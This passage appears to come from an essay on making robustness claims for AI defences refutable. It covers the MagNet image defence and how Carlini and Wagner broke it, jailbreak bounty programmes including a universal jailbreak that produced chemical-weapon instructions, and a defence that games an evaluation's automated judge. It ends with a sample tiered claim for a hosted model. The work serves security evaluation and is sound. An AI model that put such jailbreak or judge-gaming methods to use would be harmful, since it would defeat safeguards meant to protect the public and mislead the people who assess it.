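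A tiered claim is also hard to refute if its budget is vague. The developers who dismissed an attack on their image-resizing defence as "computationally impossible" had not said how much computing would count as possible. Even a budget in hours can be ambiguous. At a 1996 conference, Olafson and Jonsson of Chalmers University presented an experiment in which students tried to break into a computer system. According to the meeting's *Conference Report*, the times to a breach appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. With that distribution, about 22% of breaches take less than an hour, so one quick success doesn't refute "it takes four hours on average". Five independent testers all succeeding within an hour would refute it, because the chance of that is less than 0.1%. A claim about a minimum time is easier to refute than one about an average, because a single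 faster breach is enough.

A developer can also change the system after a break and carry on as if the claim had survived. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes finding a bug in the code that the developers of a published defence had used to test it. Changing one line reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0%. After Carlini told them, the developers proposed an extra component to stop the attack. Improving a defence is reasonable, but the improved version needs a new claim and new tests, and the old claim remains false. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update hosted language models without saying so, so outsiders may not notice the change.

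A risk figure is similarly hard to disprove when nobody can observe its weights. Suppose a provider detects five white-box attempts among 100,000 attempts of all kinds. If its monitoring catches between 1% and 10% of white-box attempts, the true number could easily be anywhere from 50 to 500, and the provider can defend any share from 0.05% to 0.5%. There seems to be no documented case of an AI developer exploiting this, but such a case would be hard to document because no record would show that the developer's chosen share was wrong. The choice matters most when it could change a decision, as with image filters A and B, whose ranking depends on the white-box share.

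The last way to keep a tiered claim from being proved wrong is to test it with attacks weaker than the tier's attackers could mount. Most of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had passed tests of this kind.

### MagNet, a claim that failed on its own terms

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed protecting an image classifier with autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to reproduce normal pictures. Because an autoencoder copies adversarial pictures less accurately than normal ones, MagNet rejects any picture whose copy differs too much from the original. It passes the rest through an autoencoder, which tends to remove small alterations, and gives the result to the classifier.

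Meng and Chen stated their claims about MagNet separately for three attackers, all of whom know everything about the classifier. The "blackbox" attacker doesn't know MagNet's parameters and, in their tests, attacked the classifier as if it had no defence. The gray-box attacker knows MagNet's design and training data but not its parameters. The white-box attacker also knows the parameters, and Meng and Chen conceded that this attacker defeats MagNet.

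MagNet's defense against the gray-box attacker uses an idea from cryptography, where security rests on a secret key that the defender picks at random. MagNet picks at random from eight autoencoders that were trained to differ from one another. With this defense, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 80% to 82%.

The test behind that figure was weak. Meng and Chen removed the part of MagNet that rejects pictures, because their attack couldn't handle it, and they prepared each adversarial picture against only one of the eight autoencoders. Accuracy was about 0% when MagNet happened to use that autoencoder and about 93% when it used another. Seven-eighths of 93% is 81%, so the result shows little more than how often MagNet used an autoencoder that the attacker hadn't prepared for. Meng and Chen assumed that fooling all eight at once would be infeasible, but they didn't try it.

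Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried this within weeks of the conference where the defence appeared. They kept to the gray-box rules, training 32 autoencoders of their own from the published design without looking at the defender's parameters. They searched for small alterations that would get a picture past all 32 and make the classifier choose a particular wrong label. To allow for differences between their copies and the real defence, they made their copies reject about ten times as many normal pictures as MagNet would.

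| Attacker | Reported by Meng and Chen | Found by later tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Blackbox" | At least 92% accuracy on handwritten digits and 76% on CIFAR-10, over ten attacks | About 90% of attacks succeeded on digits and 80% on CIFAR-10 |
| Gray-box | 80% to 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 99% of attacks succeeded on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10 |
| White-box | About 0% accuracy | No claim to refute |

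MagNet had some effect, since the attack had to alter pictures somewhat more than it would have without the defence. The average size of the change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. But Carlini and Wagner also set themselves a harder task than Meng and Chen's attacker, who only had to cause an error of any kind.

The results in the "blackbox" row come from *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018). The attacker didn't know MagNet existed and used a variant of the attack Meng and Chen had tried, with an added penalty that concentrates the changes on the pixels that matter most. The older attack succeeded on 10% of digits and 52% of CIFAR-10 pictures in the same experiments. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance and had to train their own version, so part of the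 difference on CIFAR-10 may come from a weaker copy of the defence.

Meng and Chen had warned that their good results might be due only to weak attacks. Because they had defined their attackers and given figures, other researchers could show that this was true without disputing how the claim was framed. Carlini and Wagner concluded from the case that anyone who claims gray-box robustness should at least train a copy of the defence and attack that copy.

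*Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should develop through counterexamples, following the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos. On that view, a developer may narrow a claim after an attack breaks it, and this does not evade refutation as long as the developer records the original claim as refuted.

### Remedies and their limits

A developer can give an outside party a dated copy of the tier definitions before the first attack. This prevents the developer from redrawing the tiers later, but the developer can still choose convenient definitions at the start, especially of what the attacker doesn't know. Carlini and colleagues suggest two tests for anything a defence keeps secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker must be unable to work it out by querying the system. A random crop chosen anew for each picture passes both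 tests. Private training photos fail the first because they are hard to replace, and a chatbot's system prompt often fails the second.

*Measuring a scaffold from inside*, a study of software built around a hosted language model, states four things for each of its eight predictions: the claim, the evidence so far, a way for a reviewer to check it, and the observation that would count against it. The software's operator wrote the tests, so the evidence isn't independent, but others could copy the format.

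The system must also be able to fail the test used to decide whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues imagine a defence that runs the evaluation's own automated judge on every answer and blocks whatever the judge labels unsafe. This defence would get a perfect score even if it let through harmful answers that the judge missed. They also point out that a model that repeats a harmful text when asked reveals no meaningful weakness, so an answer should count as a successful attack only if it adds something the attacker didn't supply.

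An expiry date turns "nobody will break this" into a claim that can be checked by a set date, and it forces the developer to test again as attacks improve. But a company that updates its model every week could dismiss every break as a problem with last week's version. The claim should therefore cover every version the company serves before the expiry date, and testers should have access to a frozen copy of each.

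A white-box row in every report covers the case in which the weaker tiers' secrets leak, but for a hosted model, only the developer and testers with special access can check it. If the attack succeeds 100% of the time, as it often will, the row also provides no evidence about whether the rows for weaker attackers are right.

**Outside testers and bounties.** A developer has little reason to look hard for evidence against its own claim, but an outsider can earn a bounty or a reputation by finding it. The outsider still needs access to the system and enough detail to reproduce it. Carlini and colleagues report that in Athalye and colleagues' work on published image defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them.

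The August 2026 article by Barton-Cooper and Gleave describes how a refutation can easily go unpublished. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply to join and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they can't publish without the company's consent, so the public claim may remain unchanged even after a successful jailbreak. The company also grades their reports against criteria they can't see. Developers dispute how severe findings are, and their standards differ so much that a finding rated most severe at one company may count for little at another.

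Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no confidentiality agreement and lets them publish at a time agreed with the company.

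Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposals would also help readers. Developers would publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, which would appear in published statistics. Later, an independent clearing house would grade reports for the whole industry. Even with published criteria, people could still dispute the baseline, which changes as rival models improve.

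An unclaimed bounty is also weaker evidence of robustness when the prize is too small to justify the work the tier allows. Suppose a tier allows 160 hours of expert work, worth $24,000 at $150 an hour, and a skilled team thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. The prize would have to be $120,000 for the team to break even. At the same odds, a $10,000 prize would justify only about 13 hours. A developer who cites an unclaimed bounty should therefore report the prize, the number of serious participants and the hours they spent.

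**Scored forecasts.** A provider can forecast how many attempts it will detect from each tier, and an auditor can compare the forecast with the count. Suppose the provider publishes a range for each of six months and is 90% confident in each range. If that confidence is justified and the months are independent, the count will fall outside the range in three or more months less than 2% of the time. This method works for common attacks, but it can't test a forecast about attackers who appear once a decade or whom nobody detects.

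### A sample claim for a hosted model

The provider, the model and all the figures are invented. The result that would refute the no-box tier's claim comes from the same calculation as the 16 successes for the black-box tier.

- Target: Model M, with its filters and standard system prompt, through the public chat interface. The claim covers every version the provider serves during the period, and approved testers can use a frozen copy of each.
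- Period: 1 January to 30 June 2027.
- Terms: The provider gave the tier definitions, marking guide and refuting results to an independent auditor on 1 October 2026, before testing began.
- Requests: Each test uses 200 harmful requests that the auditor keeps secret until the test starts.
- Success: The reply gives correct and usable help that the attacker's own messages didn't contain. Two outside experts must agree, using the published marking guide. The provider has no vote.

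| Tier | What the attacker has | Successes before release | Claimed success rate | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-box | Published jailbreaks and one message per request | 0 of 200 | At most 2% | 8 or more of 200, on each of two sets |
| Black-box | Two people who have broken chatbots before, 80 hours each, one named AI agent, and 1,000 messages per request | 4 of 200 | At most 5% | 16 or more of 200, on each of two sets |
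| White-box | The weights, filters and system prompt, and 500 hours on one data-centre graphics processor | 200 of 200 | No resistance claimed | None |

- Secrecy of the weights: The provider claims that no outsider has them. A leak refutes this claim and ends the no-box and black-box claims, and the provider must announce it within a day.
- Forecast: The provider expects to detect 200 to 400 black-box attempts a month and is 90% confident in that range for each month. The auditor checks the count. The forecast fails if the count falls outside the range in three or more of the six months.
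- Risk: The provider makes no claim about total risk, because it can't count white-box attempts.
- Testing: Two outside teams with no financial interest in the provider repeat the black-box test in January and April. Anyone else may apply to try. The first team to refute the black-box claim receives $120,000.
- Publication: Testers may announce a refutation as soon as the auditor confirms it. They may describe the method in general terms after a fix or after 90 days, whichever comes first.
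- Record: A refuted claim stays on the provider's website with the date of its refutation, next to any claim that replaces it.
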